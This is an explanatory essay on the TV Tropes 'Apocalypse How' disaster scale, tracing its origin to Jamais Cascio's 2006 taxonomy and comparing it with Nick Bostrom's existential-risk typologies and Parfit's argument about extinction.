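# "Apocalypse How": the TV Tropes scale of apocalypses and its use as informal risk vocabulary

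## Where the scale came from

"Apocalypse How" is a page on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, and the name of the scale it sets out. The scale sorts fictional disasters into classes by scope, meaning how much of the world or the universe is affected, and by severity, meaning how badly it is affected. TV Tropes' *Apocalypse How / Class 0* defines the lowest class as the disruption or collapse of society across a region. One of its examples is the film *28 Days Later*, in which a virus destroys Great Britain but the rest of the world can contain it because Britain is an island. The infected escape into Paris during the credits of the sequel, and a contributor notes that the story may by then have moved into Class 1, the disruption of civilization across the planet. Higher classes run up to Class X, the physical destruction of a planet, and then to the end of everything.

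The page is entertainment, and there is little evidence that anyone uses it to discuss real dangers. But its labels closely match those of a scale for real catastrophes that the futurist Jamais Cascio drew up in 2006, hoping people would be more precise about what they meant by the end of the world. Cascio's scale is the main reason to consider the page as a vocabulary of risk.

A programmer using the pseudonym "Fast Eddie" founded TV Tropes in April 2004. Contributors first wrote about the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and later covered film, novels, games, comics and fan fiction. They use "trope" to mean a recurring narrative or plot device, such as the "Colony Drop", in which somebody brings a space colony down on a planet. Volunteers, who call themselves tropers, write and maintain the site. They have had to register before editing since October 2010, but the site has no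 notability standard for the works it covers, so an obscure piece of fan fiction can be listed on the Class 0 page alongside *Watchmen*. Tropers also point out real situations that resemble a trope, and they write about science, history and politics in the same informal style. Leslie Whitford, who reviewed the site for the journal *Reference Reviews* in 2015, admired it as an example of linked data but thought it lacked accountability as a reliable resource. That weakness matters more if someone uses the classes to discuss real dangers than it does in a guide to fiction, because no editor or specialist has to approve a definition before it is published.

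### Two terms from the study of risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. The threshold for "very serious" is a matter of convention. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, lists two thresholds. One proposal uses 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population. With about eight billion people alive, the second threshold is about 80 times higher than the first in lives.

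An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a typology of such risks in *Existential Risks* (2002), published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The paper considers both familiar dangers such as nuclear war and the prospect of radically transforming technologies such as nanotechnology and machine intelligence. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten the entire future of humanity.

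The two terms differ mainly in that an existential catastrophe must be permanent. A plague that killed half of all people would be a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds above, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt over two centuries. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify as existential even if few people died when it was established. Unless everyone dies, then, the death toll alone cannot determine which term applies.

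### Cascio's eschatological taxonomy

Cascio published "An Eschatological Taxonomy" on his website, Open the Future, in December 2006. Eschatology is the study of the end of the world. Cascio had co-founded the environmental site Worldchanging and worked with the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. In an explanation published by the group blog Boing Boing on 2 January 2007, he wrote that he had grown tired of a year of talk about the end of the world from the writer James Howard Kunstler, the scientist James Lovelock and assorted "apocophiles". He therefore proposed an "Apocalypse Richter Scale of sorts", so that people discussing the end of the world could agree on how bad it would be.

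He complained about vocabulary. Lovelock's 2006 book *The Revenge of Gaia* warned of runaway warming that would turn most of the tropics to desert. That would be terrible, but it is different from the sterilization of the planet, and a headline writer can call either one the apocalypse.

The scale has seven classes, one of them in two parts. Michael Anissimov, in *Classifying Extinction Risks*, an undated report for the Lifeboat Foundation (a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival), reproduced the names and examples:

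| Class | Cascio's name | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regional Catastrophe | minor asteroid impact; moderate-case global warming; local thermonuclear war |
| 1 | Human Die-Back | moderate asteroid impact; extreme-case global warming; global thermonuclear war |
| 2 | Civilization Extinction | significant asteroid impact; worst-case global warming; early molecular nanotech warfare |
| 3 (first part) | Human Extinction-Engineered | targeted nano-plague; engineered sterility, if people have not gained radically longer lives |
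| 3 (second part) | Human Extinction-Natural | major asteroid impact; melting of methane clathrates |
| 4 | Biosphere Extinction | massive asteroid impact; return of an "Iceball Earth"; late molecular nanotech warfare |
| 5 | Planetary Extinction | impact of an asteroid the size of a dwarf planet; nearby gamma-ray burst |
| X | Planetary Elimination | post-Singularity beings take the planet apart for computronium |

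Among the examples, molecular nanotechnology would consist of machines that build things atom by atom; nobody has made such machines. Methane clathrates are icy deposits under the seabed and in permafrost that would release methane, a strong greenhouse gas, if they melted. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than ours begins to improve itself very fast, and computronium is matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Cascio's tone seems playful in his explanation for Boing Boing, where he wrote of "the added fun" of Class X, at the top of the scale.

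Cascio sorted apocalypses by outcome rather than cause. Asteroids appear in every class from 0 to 5, with a larger rock each time, and global warming appears in the first three, so a person who says "asteroid impact" or "climate change" still has to say how severe it is. The exception is Class 3, where he divided a single outcome, the end of the human species, according to whether people or nature caused it.

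In Class 0, the lowest on his scale, millions to hundreds of millions of people die. Civilization in the affected regions is effectively gone, but large parts of humankind keep their present society and technology. Species local to the disaster probably die off, and refugees, fallout and other after-effects may add to the toll. In Class 1, the next class up, several billion people or more die, and global civilization falls back to pre-industrial or barely industrial conditions. Humanity survives in pockets, some much better off than others. Most animals and plants that were already close to extinction disappear, while most others survive and eventually flourish.

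Cascio gave each of these entries two judgements about the chance of recovery, one for humankind and one for ecosystems. In Class 0 he called both chances excellent. In Class 1 the chance for humankind drops to moderate, while the chance for ecosystems stays excellent. These judgements are probably the most useful part of the taxonomy for anyone interested in the difference between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe, since that difference depends on recovery. Rating the two separately also allows for a disaster that ruins human prospects but leaves most of the living world in fairly good shape. Each judgement is a single adjective, though, and "moderate" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

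The comparison with the Richter scale is loose, as Cascio acknowledged with the words "of sorts". Seismologists calculate a magnitude from a measured quantity, and each step up the scale multiplies that quantity by the same factor. Cascio's classes are ordered descriptions with gaps between them. For example, a disaster that killed one billion people would fall between Class 0, which stops at hundreds of millions of deaths, and Class 1, which starts at several billion. Humans are extinct from Class 3 upwards, so the higher classes differ only in what else is destroyed, first the biosphere and eventually the planet itself.

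Anissimov liked Cascio's taxonomy mainly because he thought outsiders would tolerate it. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential risks partly by what they would do to "posthumanity", a future condition in which technology has radically enhanced human beings. That idea appeals to transhumanists, who favour such enhancement, but Anissimov, who was writing for them, thought it excluded everyone else. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the field, supports his worry by describing the field's first wave as explicitly transhumanist. Cascio's list, by contrast, had already reached a general audience through Boing Boing. Anissimov also praised its concreteness, because a person who hears only of "risks from advanced biotechnology" may picture video game monsters. His one objection as a publicist was that the list had slightly too many words and categories to spread by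 word of mouth.

Anissimov then used the scale to filter risks, an early example of roughly the use Cascio had hoped for. He excluded Classes 0 and 1 because he thought they posed no real risk to the species as a whole, and kept Class 2 because most forces able to wipe out civilization could probably wipe out the species too. But a few paragraphs later he reminded readers that an existential risk "can set humanity way back" without necessarily killing everyone. Class 1 sets humanity back to before the factory age, so it should have stayed in under that loose definition. Under Bostrom's stricter definition, whether it belongs depends on whether the setback is permanent. Anissimov used the scale to set a clear cutoff without settling what counted as an existential risk.

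Cascio's thinking had moved on by 2019, when he argued in an article that the apocalypse probably won't be quick or final and is better thought of as an environment than as an event. His example was climate change, a slow apocalypse whose scale people find hard to picture. This view fits a little awkwardly with a list of end states, but it continues his earlier theme that popular talk of doom is careless about what doom would actually be like.

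### The credit to Bruce Sterling

On the Apocalypse How page, tropers say their scale derives in part from science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling's analysis of how the real world could end, but the labels are the same as Cascio's, or nearly so. Both scales start at 0, place a Class X above the numbered classes, and split only Class 3 in two, with tropers labeling the halves 3a and 3b. Both also define Class 0 as a regional disaster and Class 1 as a worldwide one that civilization survives. Tropers add a Class 6 and several grades beyond X, which a scale for disasters on Earth would hardly need. It is hard to believe that two people independently added a Class X and split the same class, though both could have chosen to start at zero. Since tropers themselves trace their scale to an analysis of the real world, they almost certainly borrowed from Cascio rather than the reverse.

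The simplest guess about Sterling's role is that he passed Cascio's scale on to his own readers, and that a troper saw it there and credited him with it. Sterling had a habit of sharing other people's work. In December 2006, the month of Cascio's taxonomy, Boing Boing's *Big (and toasty) Changes Ahead* (2006) quoted an issue of his Viridian Design newsletter in which he relayed a gloomy year-end essay by another futurist, John L. Petersen, and added his own remarks throughout in triple brackets. Someone reading such an issue quickly could easily have remembered Sterling as the author.

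Sterling also had the means. Two days after Boing Boing ran Cascio's explanation, he said in an online discussion, *State of the World 2007*, that he had no public list of bookmarks unless his *Wired* blog counted, and that he used search engines to hunt for new words (Sterling, 2007). An "eschatological taxonomy" would have appealed to him. Two days later, he quoted and answered a participant there who had brought up a question Cascio had raised at Worldchanging, so people around him were discussing Cascio's ideas. In January 2009 he wrote about TV Tropes for *Wired*, calling its style "wry fanfic analysis".

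None of this shows that Sterling ever reposted the scale, and no such post has been found, so the link through him is an inference. He may have written some other analysis that tropers combined with Cascio's classes, which would fit the words "in part" in their credit. The evidence for descent from Cascio is stronger because it rests on the labels themselves and doesn't depend on Sterling's involvement.

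### Wikipedia's pairing with Bostrom

By the spring of 2008, Wikipedia was also citing Cascio's taxonomy. Its article *Risks to civilization, humans and planet Earth* opened with a version of Bostrom's grid, which classifies risks by scope (personal, regional or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). The editors stated that the article would cover only risks that were at least global and terminal, those that would annihilate intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In the next sentence they referred readers to Cascio for "an alternative classification system", but they didn't explain how the two systems fitted together.

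The article paired an informal scale from a futurist's website with an academic typology, where people with a casual interest in the subject were likely to see them. The pairing had little effect on the rest of the article. The scenarios that followed included a giant tsunami along the east coast of the United States, which the editors admitted could not destroy humanity and which Cascio would presumably have put in Class 0. A later list included both nuclear war and the danger that the internet would run out of IPv4 addresses, "leading to global chaos and discomfort".

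## How the scale grades an apocalypse

Tropers grade a disaster on two lists of steps, one for scope and one for severity, and then look for a class that combines them. The scope steps go from city to region, continent, planet, star system, galaxy and universe. The next steps are the multiverse, a collection of universes, and the omniverse, which on TV Tropes means everything in a fictional franchise, including its alternate timelines and merely possible universes.

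The least severe level is societal disruption, in which many people die but civilization survives in a reduced state. Societal collapse leaves organised society in a few pockets at most. Species extinction is the end of one species, usually humans, and total extinction is the end of all life. Physical annihilation also destroys the place itself. For a galaxy, according to TV Tropes, this includes billions of stars, the nebulae and the giant black hole at the centre. The most severe level, metaphysical annihilation, removes something from history as well as from space, so that it never existed. This level is useful mainly for describing fiction.

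Scope matters to survivors partly because they can leave the area of a small enough disaster, whereas escaping one of planetary scope or larger generally requires a spaceship. Under the TV Tropes definition of Class 0, people may escape the worst by moving somewhere unaffected, though a large migration may cause a refugee crisis in neighbouring areas, and the loss of a large nation can damage the world economy for decades. In the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, the surviving Americans move to Mexico when North America freezes.

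### From pairs of steps to classes

Each class is a label for a pair of steps, or occasionally for more than one pair.

| Class | Scope | Severity | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | region (in practice also a city or town) | societal disruption or collapse | a virus destroys Great Britain in *28 Days Later* |
| 1 | planet | societal disruption | half of all living creatures die in the Avengers films |
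| 2 | planet | societal collapse | a handful of places keep any organised society in the last age of *Cloud Atlas* |
| 3a, 3b | planet | species extinction | the survivors of a war in *Elfen Lied* may yet finish each other off |
| 4 | planet | extinction of most higher life | the spiders of *Arachnophobia*, if nobody had stopped them |
| 5 | planet | extinction of nearly all life | a blight consumes the crops and the breathable air in *Interstellar*, if it runs its course |
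| 6 | planet | total extinction | possibly a direct hit by the asteroid in *Armageddon* |
| X | planet | physical annihilation | Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* |
| X-2 | star system | physical annihilation | a star goes, and its planets with it |
| X-3 | galaxy | physical annihilation | the heroes blow up the Milky Way in the comic *Dreadstar* |
| X-4 | universe | physical annihilation | *Doctor Who* comes close when every star but our own substitute sun vanishes |
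| X-5 | multiverse | physical annihilation | the god Zeno could do this to his own timeline in *Dragon Ball Super* |
| Z | omniverse | physical annihilation or worse | every universe and timeline ends |

Classes 4 to 6 cover the outcomes between the end of one species and the destruction of the planet, a range that the severity list treats as a single step, total extinction. The wording in those three rows follows tropers' loose use of the labels. The TV Tropes contributor who graded the *Armageddon* asteroid wrote "Class 6 or X", so Class 6 is presumably a dead planet that is still in one piece.

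The two halves of Class 3 are harder to tell apart, and tropers do not seem to follow Cascio's division between engineered (3a) and natural (3b) extinction consistently. One TV Tropes contributor thinks the worldwide flooding in the film *Reminiscence* could slide into 3a, although that half would suit a designed plague better than a flood. Another entry gives 3b as the upper limit for a poisonous metal in the manga *One Piece* that would have killed far more people if its government owners had shared it with the world. Other entries give only "Class 3".

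TV Tropes introduces Class Z as having three forms but lists four, ranked largely by how hard it would be to bring everything back. In Z-1, everything physical is gone, but a sufficiently powerful being might reverse the damage. Z-2 is metaphysical annihilation, which leaves nothing to recover, so a god would have to create a new reality. Z-3 destroys the gods as well. Z-4 destroys the real world along with the fiction, so it has no examples.

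At this end of the scale, the grade also depends on how many universes a writer has invented. Zeno's power would be Class X-5 because other timelines, each with its own Zeno, would survive. The *Doctor Who* episode "The Big Bang" gets a Z because of one easily missed line in the previous episode.

### Pairs that have no class

Nine scopes and six severities make 54 possible pairs, and the classes cover about a quarter of them. Scope goes from regional in Class 0 to planetary in Class 1, then stays planetary through Class X while severity rises from disruption to physical annihilation. After Class X, scope widens while severity stays the same, until Class Z adds metaphysical annihilation at the top of the scale.

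Along the path, every class from Class 1 upwards is at least as wide and at least as severe as the class below it, so nobody has to decide whether a wide disaster is worse than a severe one. Disasters off the path raise that question. In Ben Croshaw's novel *Jam*, a substance that swallows living things covers Australia, and a TV Tropes contributor called the result "a regional Class 5". Australia has roughly a third of one percent of the world's people, so the disaster kills far fewer people than most entries in Class 1, but Australians would have good reason to rank it higher. Neither list of steps has a rule for choosing between these rankings.

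The same difficulty affects the lowest step of the scale. Class 0 includes the collapse of a region, while Class 1 requires only the disruption of a planet. Collapse is more severe than disruption, so tropers put scope ahead of severity when they rank Class 1 higher. But TV Tropes also defines Class 0 to include a worldwide event that doesn't kill "a significant fraction of the world population". This puts severity ahead of scope, because it places a worldwide disaster in a class meant for regions.

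TV Tropes contributors describe a disaster that fits no class in two ways. One is to add an adjective to an existing class. On the page for Class X-3, one contributor describes the war in the computer game *Total Annihilation* as essentially "a galaxy-wide Class 2", and another uses "Soft X-3" for a weapon in *Stargate SG-1* that could kill everything in the Milky Way but leave the galaxy itself intact. The other way is to name the disaster's scale and severity instead of a class. An entry about a wiki of invented universes uses "Multiversal-Scale Metaphysical Annihilation", which its writer then translates as a localized mixture of Z-2 and Z-3.

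Naming the steps is clearer, but not every pair of scope and severity makes sense. In *Kimi No Na Iowa*, a piece of fan fiction on TV Tropes, the villains want to kill everyone in Japan and the United States. The contributor calls this "Regional Species Extinction", though no species would go extinct, because most people live elsewhere. Species extinction is an awkward step of severity for any area smaller than the species' range.

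### Three graded stories

In *Avengers: Infinity War*, the villain Thanos destroys half of all life in the universe. The event is universal in scope and its severity, on Earth at least, is societal disruption, a combination for which the scale has no class. A contributor to TV Tropes therefore treats it as a Class 1 that happened on every planet at once, adding that Earth might have fallen into total collapse without the Avengers and that most other planets had no such help. Some of those planets may therefore belong in Class 2.

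Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* poses a similar problem. Its heroes use a weapon that brings down civilization on millions of worlds. A troper listed the novel under Class X-3, the physical destruction of a galaxy, while admitting on the same TV Tropes page that it was arguably "a very parallel Class 1 or 2". Thanos gets a low grade because tropers counted the damage to each planet, while Vinge's heroes get a high one based on the number of planets. Either method would be reasonable, but tropers don't apply one consistently.

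TV Tropes rates the Japanese manga series *Attack on Titan* "a 1.5", between two classes, even though its disaster affects only one planet. An army of giants kills 80% of the people outside Paradis Island, and the rest of the world falls from roughly mid-twentieth-century technology to that of the eighteenth century. The number of deaths can't fully explain the rating, because the same page gives an ordinary Class 1 to a story in which an engineered plague kills 90% of humanity. Perhaps the lost technology accounts for the extra half.

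Another 1.5, the animated series *Super Dimension Fortress Macross*, makes even that doubtful. Aliens kill most of humanity, but the survivors capture automated alien factories and then advance faster than they did before the attack. All The Tropes, a sister wiki with the same definition of the class, also uses half-classes. Its page *Apocalypse How/Class 1* lists the French film *Time of the Wolf* as "maybe" a 1.5, while TV Tropes lists it as a possible Class 2. Nobody has defined the point midway between disruption and collapse, so no one can show that either contributor is wrong.

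*28 Days Later* is hard to grade because the scale has no step between a region and a planet. The TV Tropes contributor first suggests Class 1 for the sequel, then offers "a much larger scale Class 0" covering all of Europe, which fits the evidence in the film better. But a Class 0 that can include a continent is very broad, particularly as the same page also lists *Carrie*, in which a teenager with psychic powers wrecks one town. The smallest entry may be a refinery in a novel about the soldier Ciaphas Cain, which qualifies because it was the only civilization on its planet.

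### No threshold for deaths

The definitions of Class 0 and Class 1 give no numbers. The closest they come is "a significant fraction", which tropers have interpreted very differently. On All The Tropes, Class 1 includes a *Doctor Who* story in which 10% of the population dies, the plagues of the role-playing game *Shadowrun*, which kill about a quarter, and John Ringo's Posleen novels, in which roughly five people in six die. It also includes Stephen King's *The Stand*, where influenza kills 99.44% of humanity, which the contributor calls "a high Class 1, verging on Class 2". With today's population of about eight billion, over seven billion people would survive the mildest of these examples and about 45 million the deadliest.

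Class 0 overlaps with this range. Its TV Tropes page lists *Mobile Suit Gundam*, in which part of a space colony falls on Sydney. The entry mentions in passing that each side in the war lost half its population within a week. Thanos killed the same proportion, and that was enough for Class 1.

Class 1 and Class 2 seem to differ in how much still works afterwards. In *Lucifer's Hammer*, a novel about a comet strike followed by nuclear war, the survivors still have a nuclear power station, some regional government and contact with people who can plausibly claim to be the national government. TV Tropes therefore keeps it in Class 1, although its opening looks much worse. For the British television series *Survivors*, a contributor to All The Tropes bases the grade on the knowledge that remains in books. This is a sensible test, since a society with engineers and libraries can rebuild from a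 small population more easily than one without them.

Tropers do not apply the scale evenly, even to nearly identical outcomes. At the end of *Escape from L.A.*, a satellite weapon knocks out every source of electrical power on Earth and supposedly sets civilization back 500 years. TV Tropes lists this as Class 1. In the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, an alien stops a swarm of machines with a pulse that also cuts off electricity, and a TV Tropes contributor writes that this may be Class 2 if the effect is permanent.

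Contributors sometimes disagree about a single story. *The Day After Tomorrow* is listed under both Class 0 and Class 1, as is the upheaval that follows the first appearance of superpowers in *My Hero Academia*. In the Class 0 entry for *My Hero Academia*, the chaos destroys several countries and holds back technology before eventually subsiding, while in the Class 1 entry it amounts to a short dark age for the whole world. No one appears to have reconciled the entries, and the pages are lists of examples, which don't have to be consistent.

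The class can also depend on whose disaster is being graded. By the end of *Elfen Lied*, a war has left humans in Class 1 but nearly wiped out their enemies, the Diclonii, who therefore suffer a Class 3. In *WALL-E*, most people seem to have left a ruined Earth on cruise ships, where a decaying civilization continues. The TV Tropes contributor puts the film in Class 1 but adds that it is a Class 4 for Earth. The scale defines scope as a region of space, so grading the people who left gives a different class from grading the planet they left.

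### Grades for things that never happen

Many of the TV Tropes entries concern disasters that somebody prevents. Lex Luthor's plan to sink California in *Superman: The Movie*, for example, is listed under Class 0. *Armageddon* is graded Class 0 for the asteroid fragments that destroy a couple of cities, and Class 6 or X for the collision that the heroes avert. *Arachnophobia* is graded Class 0 for the danger to one town, and Class 4 for what would happen if the spiders bred.

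Giving a story two grades is useful because it separates the harm done from the harm that was possible. But the second grade depends on how far the contributor follows the chain of events. The TV Tropes entry for *Interstellar* puts the Earth's present state in Class 1 and forecasts at least a Class 5. The forecast assumes that the blight keeps spreading and that nobody finds a cure, but the contributor doesn't estimate how likely either is.

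The scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks disasters without measuring the distance between them. Class 2 is worse than Class 1 and Class 3 is worse than Class 2, but the two steps need not be equal. Between X-3 and X-4, the damage goes from one galaxy to all of them, of which there are at least hundreds of billions. This is why "1.5" is a figure of speech. Averaging the classes of several disasters, or multiplying a class by a probability to get something like an expected loss, would produce a meaningless number.

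The grading does not depend on probability or time. Under "Real Life", the TV Tropes page for Class X-3 describes what will probably happen to galaxies over trillions of years. Close encounters will throw most of the dead stars into intergalactic space, the central black hole will swallow the others, and much later the black hole will evaporate. The same class includes the destruction of the galaxy in *Commander Keen 5*, which happens whenever the player loses.

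## How the classes compare with Bostrom's typology

Like the TV Tropes scale, Bostrom's typology classifies disasters by scope and severity. But Bostrom measures scope by the people at risk rather than the space they occupy, and his definitions include the chance of recovery. The two schemes match fairly well on smaller disasters but differ on existential ones.

### The grid of 2002

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly the outcome would affect each person in the group) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid of six boxes. He marked one box with an X and put an example in each of the others.

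| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risks) |
| Local | recession in a country | genocide |
| Personal | theft of your car | death |

People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least cope with it. A terminal disaster either annihilates them or irreversibly cripples them, leaving them far less able to live the life they aspire to. A disaster can be terminal without killing anyone, as a life sentence in prison is for one person and permanent enslavement is for a whole people.

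In Bostrom's typology, an existential risk is both global and terminal. He classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. He also did not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, since it could be terminal for the cities most likely to be attacked but not for humankind.

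Bostrom's grid does not include probability, but he noted that one could add it. He used probability to mean the best estimate available at the time, so he counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk. Some people had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which was only later shown to be impossible.

Bostrom then divided existential disasters into four kinds, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". In a bang, a fairly sudden accident or attack wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity is reached, but it is only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually and permanently loses almost everything we value.

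Bostrom's bangs alone would occupy much of the upper half of Apocalypse How. They include an engineered virus, which would be a Class 3 if it killed only humans, and tiny self-copying machines that eat the biosphere, which would be around Class 5 or 6. A superintelligent computer told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device, which tropers would presumably call an X-2. A physics experiment that destabilized empty space could do more damage, since the destruction would spread through the galaxy and beyond at the speed of light. Bostrom put all of these in one category because they have the same result for humanity.

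### The 2013 revision

Bostrom extended both axes in his 2013 paper and renamed intensity "severity". A disaster can now be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, with "crushing" meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He also added two levels above global scope. Trans-generational disasters affect humanity for numerous generations, and pan-generational ones affect all or almost all future generations. An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing.

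The new grid includes the example of a short-lived global tyranny, which is crushing but not existential because its scope is only global. In 2002 Bostrom had classed the decade-long Reich as endurable because it would end. By 2013 he was expressing duration mainly through scope, so a brief tyranny could count as crushing for the people who live under it.

Bostrom also replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes based on technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest anyone could feasibly reach.

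| Bostrom's class | What happens | Possible forms |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | humanity dies out before reaching maturity | a sudden or gradual end |
| Permanent stagnation | humanity survives but never reaches maturity | a collapse without recovery; a plateau; repeated collapses |
| Flawed realisation | humanity reaches maturity in a dismally flawed way that nobody can put right | machines without consciousness replace people; an excellent start that is bound to decay |
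| Subsequent ruination | humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them | an encounter with hostile aliens |

Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not just *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a catastrophe, and he thought it might be very desirable. Extinction need not be a catastrophe either. If humanity had realised a reasonably large part of its potential before the universe ran down, Bostrom would call the outcome an existential success, while on the TV Tropes scale the end of the universe would be around Class X-4.

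### Six cases

The placements below are inferences from the definitions, since neither Bostrom nor tropers graded this set of cases.

| Case | Apocalypse How | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 10 million people | Class 0 | global, endurable | global, endurable | no |
| A war kills half of humanity, and the survivors recover | Class 1 | global, endurable | global or trans-generational; severity unclear | no |
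| Civilization collapses and never recovers | Class 2 | crunch | permanent stagnation | yes |
| Humans die out, but other life survives | Class 3 | bang, if sudden | human extinction | yes |
| A permanent worldwide tyranny kills few people | Class 1 at most, or none | crunch or shriek | permanent stagnation or flawed realisation | yes, if it drastically limits humanity's potential |
| Somebody dismantles Earth after people have settled elsewhere | Class X | probably global, endurable | probably endurable, whatever its scope | no, if the settlements can flourish |

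The pandemic is worldwide but stays in Class 0 because TV Tropes makes an exception for events with few deaths, and 10 million people are about an eighth of one percent of humanity. The war resembles one in *Legend of the Galactic Heroes* that TV Tropes lists under Class 1. A nuclear exchange in that story reduces the world's population to one billion, and order takes about 90 years to return.

Bostrom's severity scale is awkward to apply to a war that kills half the population. The war is crushing for those who die and might be endurable for the rest, but his grid assigns one severity to the whole population. His earlier treatment of a conventional world war suggests that he would consider humanity as a whole and call the war endurable.

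In the first four cases, existential catastrophe begins at Class 2, but only because the collapse in the third case is permanent. Tropers' definition of collapse allows for eventual recovery, so Class 2 also includes a collapse that lasts 200 years, which isn't existential. The distinction between permanent and recoverable collapse is central to the risk literature. The entry *civilizational collapse* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, defines collapse as a drastic worldwide loss of population or of political, economic or social complexity "for an extended period of time". It adds that the philosopher Toby Ord treats only the unrecoverable kind as a main type of existential catastrophe.

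Most collapses may well be recoverable. Bostrom thought one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so anyone predicting a permanent collapse needs to explain what would stop them. For example, the disaster might have destroyed a critical resource, or people might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization and be unable to get rid of the knowledge. Without such an explanation, Class 2 is a reasonable category for disasters that are terrible but not existential.

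The tyranny is a more serious mismatch. Bostrom suggested that ubiquitous surveillance and the chemical manipulation of people's brains might make a regime impossible to overthrow. The result would be permanent stagnation if its rulers also blocked technological progress, or a flawed realisation if they had already reached technological maturity. Neither outcome requires many deaths. TV Tropes lists King Piccolo's conquest of the Earth in the backstory of *Dragon Ball Z* as Class 1, so a troper might give a permanent tyranny the same grade. Another could call it a worldwide Class 0, or say that an orderly dictatorship hasn't disrupted society and so isn't an apocalypse.

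S-risks, which involve astronomical suffering, have no place on the TV Tropes scale for a similar reason. The scale measures severity from disruption to annihilation, and a galaxy full of suffering beings might still function normally. TV Tropes does list *Danganronpa 3*, in which the villain creates a world of "despair and suffering", but society also falls apart in that story, which is enough for Class 1. Bostrom's typology could make room for such risks. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, he said that severity could be extended to a "hellish" level for states much worse than death, and scope to a "cosmic" one, but he did not explore either.

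From Class 3 upwards, the grades may make no difference to humanity's fate, because humanity is extinct whether or not the planet survives. Bostrom noted, however, that another intelligent species might evolve to replace us, and that this would be less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes and our other close relatives. The difference between Class 3 and Class 4 could therefore matter a little to the future of intelligent life, and it would matter a great deal to other animals.

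By contrast, a Class X event, which destroys Earth, might not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom pointed out that once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster confined to one planet can kill everyone. The loss of Earth would still be enormous, but "physical location has no intrinsic moral importance", as Greaves (2023) put it in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Cascio's example for Class X, in which superhuman beings take the planet apart to build computers, is harder to judge. It might not be existential if those beings were conscious, thriving descendants of ours, but it almost certainly would be if they had killed everyone and felt nothing.

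These differences arise because tropers measure how much of a place a disaster destroys, whereas Bostrom measures how much value it removes from the whole of the future. The two measures often go together, because widespread destruction usually kills the people who would have had that future. They diverge when people survive with no prospects, or when they lose a planet they no longer depend on.

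### Parfit's argument for a break at extinction

Bostrom argues for treating existential catastrophes as a separate class, drawing on a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

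With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, but the second would also end human history. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and Parfit expected Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years. By Bostrom's rough calculation, if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, that makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. This is more than a million times the present population, even without any settlement of space.

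Apocalypse How has a boundary at extinction, but an ordinal scale can't show how large the gap is there. A war that killed 99% of humanity might be placed in Class 1, because a TV Tropes contributor put the influenza in *The Stand* there, and it kills slightly more.

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of the first war having a future worth living. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objected that this isn't guaranteed, because a permanent and repressive world government could prevent worthwhile lives as effectively as extinction. The gap between peace and the worst survivable disasters might then be as great as that between Parfit's two wars. This supports Bostrom's decision to include more than extinction.

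The calculation also treats future lives as worth as much as present ones, which Bostrom stated as a simplifying assumption. Greaves noted that it is less clear how bad extinction is on a "person-affecting" view, which roughly means judging outcomes by what they do to particular people. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering may doubt that extinction would be bad at all, and some think the end of humanity would be good for other animals. Bostrom avoided part of this dispute by defining every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even a relatively benign one. This definition does not settle whether the break in value is where Parfit put it.

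### Problems with Bostrom's own scheme

Torres also objected to the grid itself. The version that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* had a "transgenerational" step above the global one. Torres argued that personal, local and global describe how far harm extends in space, while "transgenerational" also describes how long it lasts, so the axis mixes two kinds of category. The grid has no box for a harm that is both personal and transgenerational, such as a survivable mutation that parents pass on to their children and that could affect one family indefinitely.

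One could reply that Bostrom defined scope as the size of the population at risk, which includes future people, so every step can be read as a larger number of people. This defends the idea behind the axis, but the grid still has no place for the family with the mutation, because it includes later generations only after including the whole world. The gap does little harm when picking out existential risks, which are always global, but it is a fault in a typology of risks in general.

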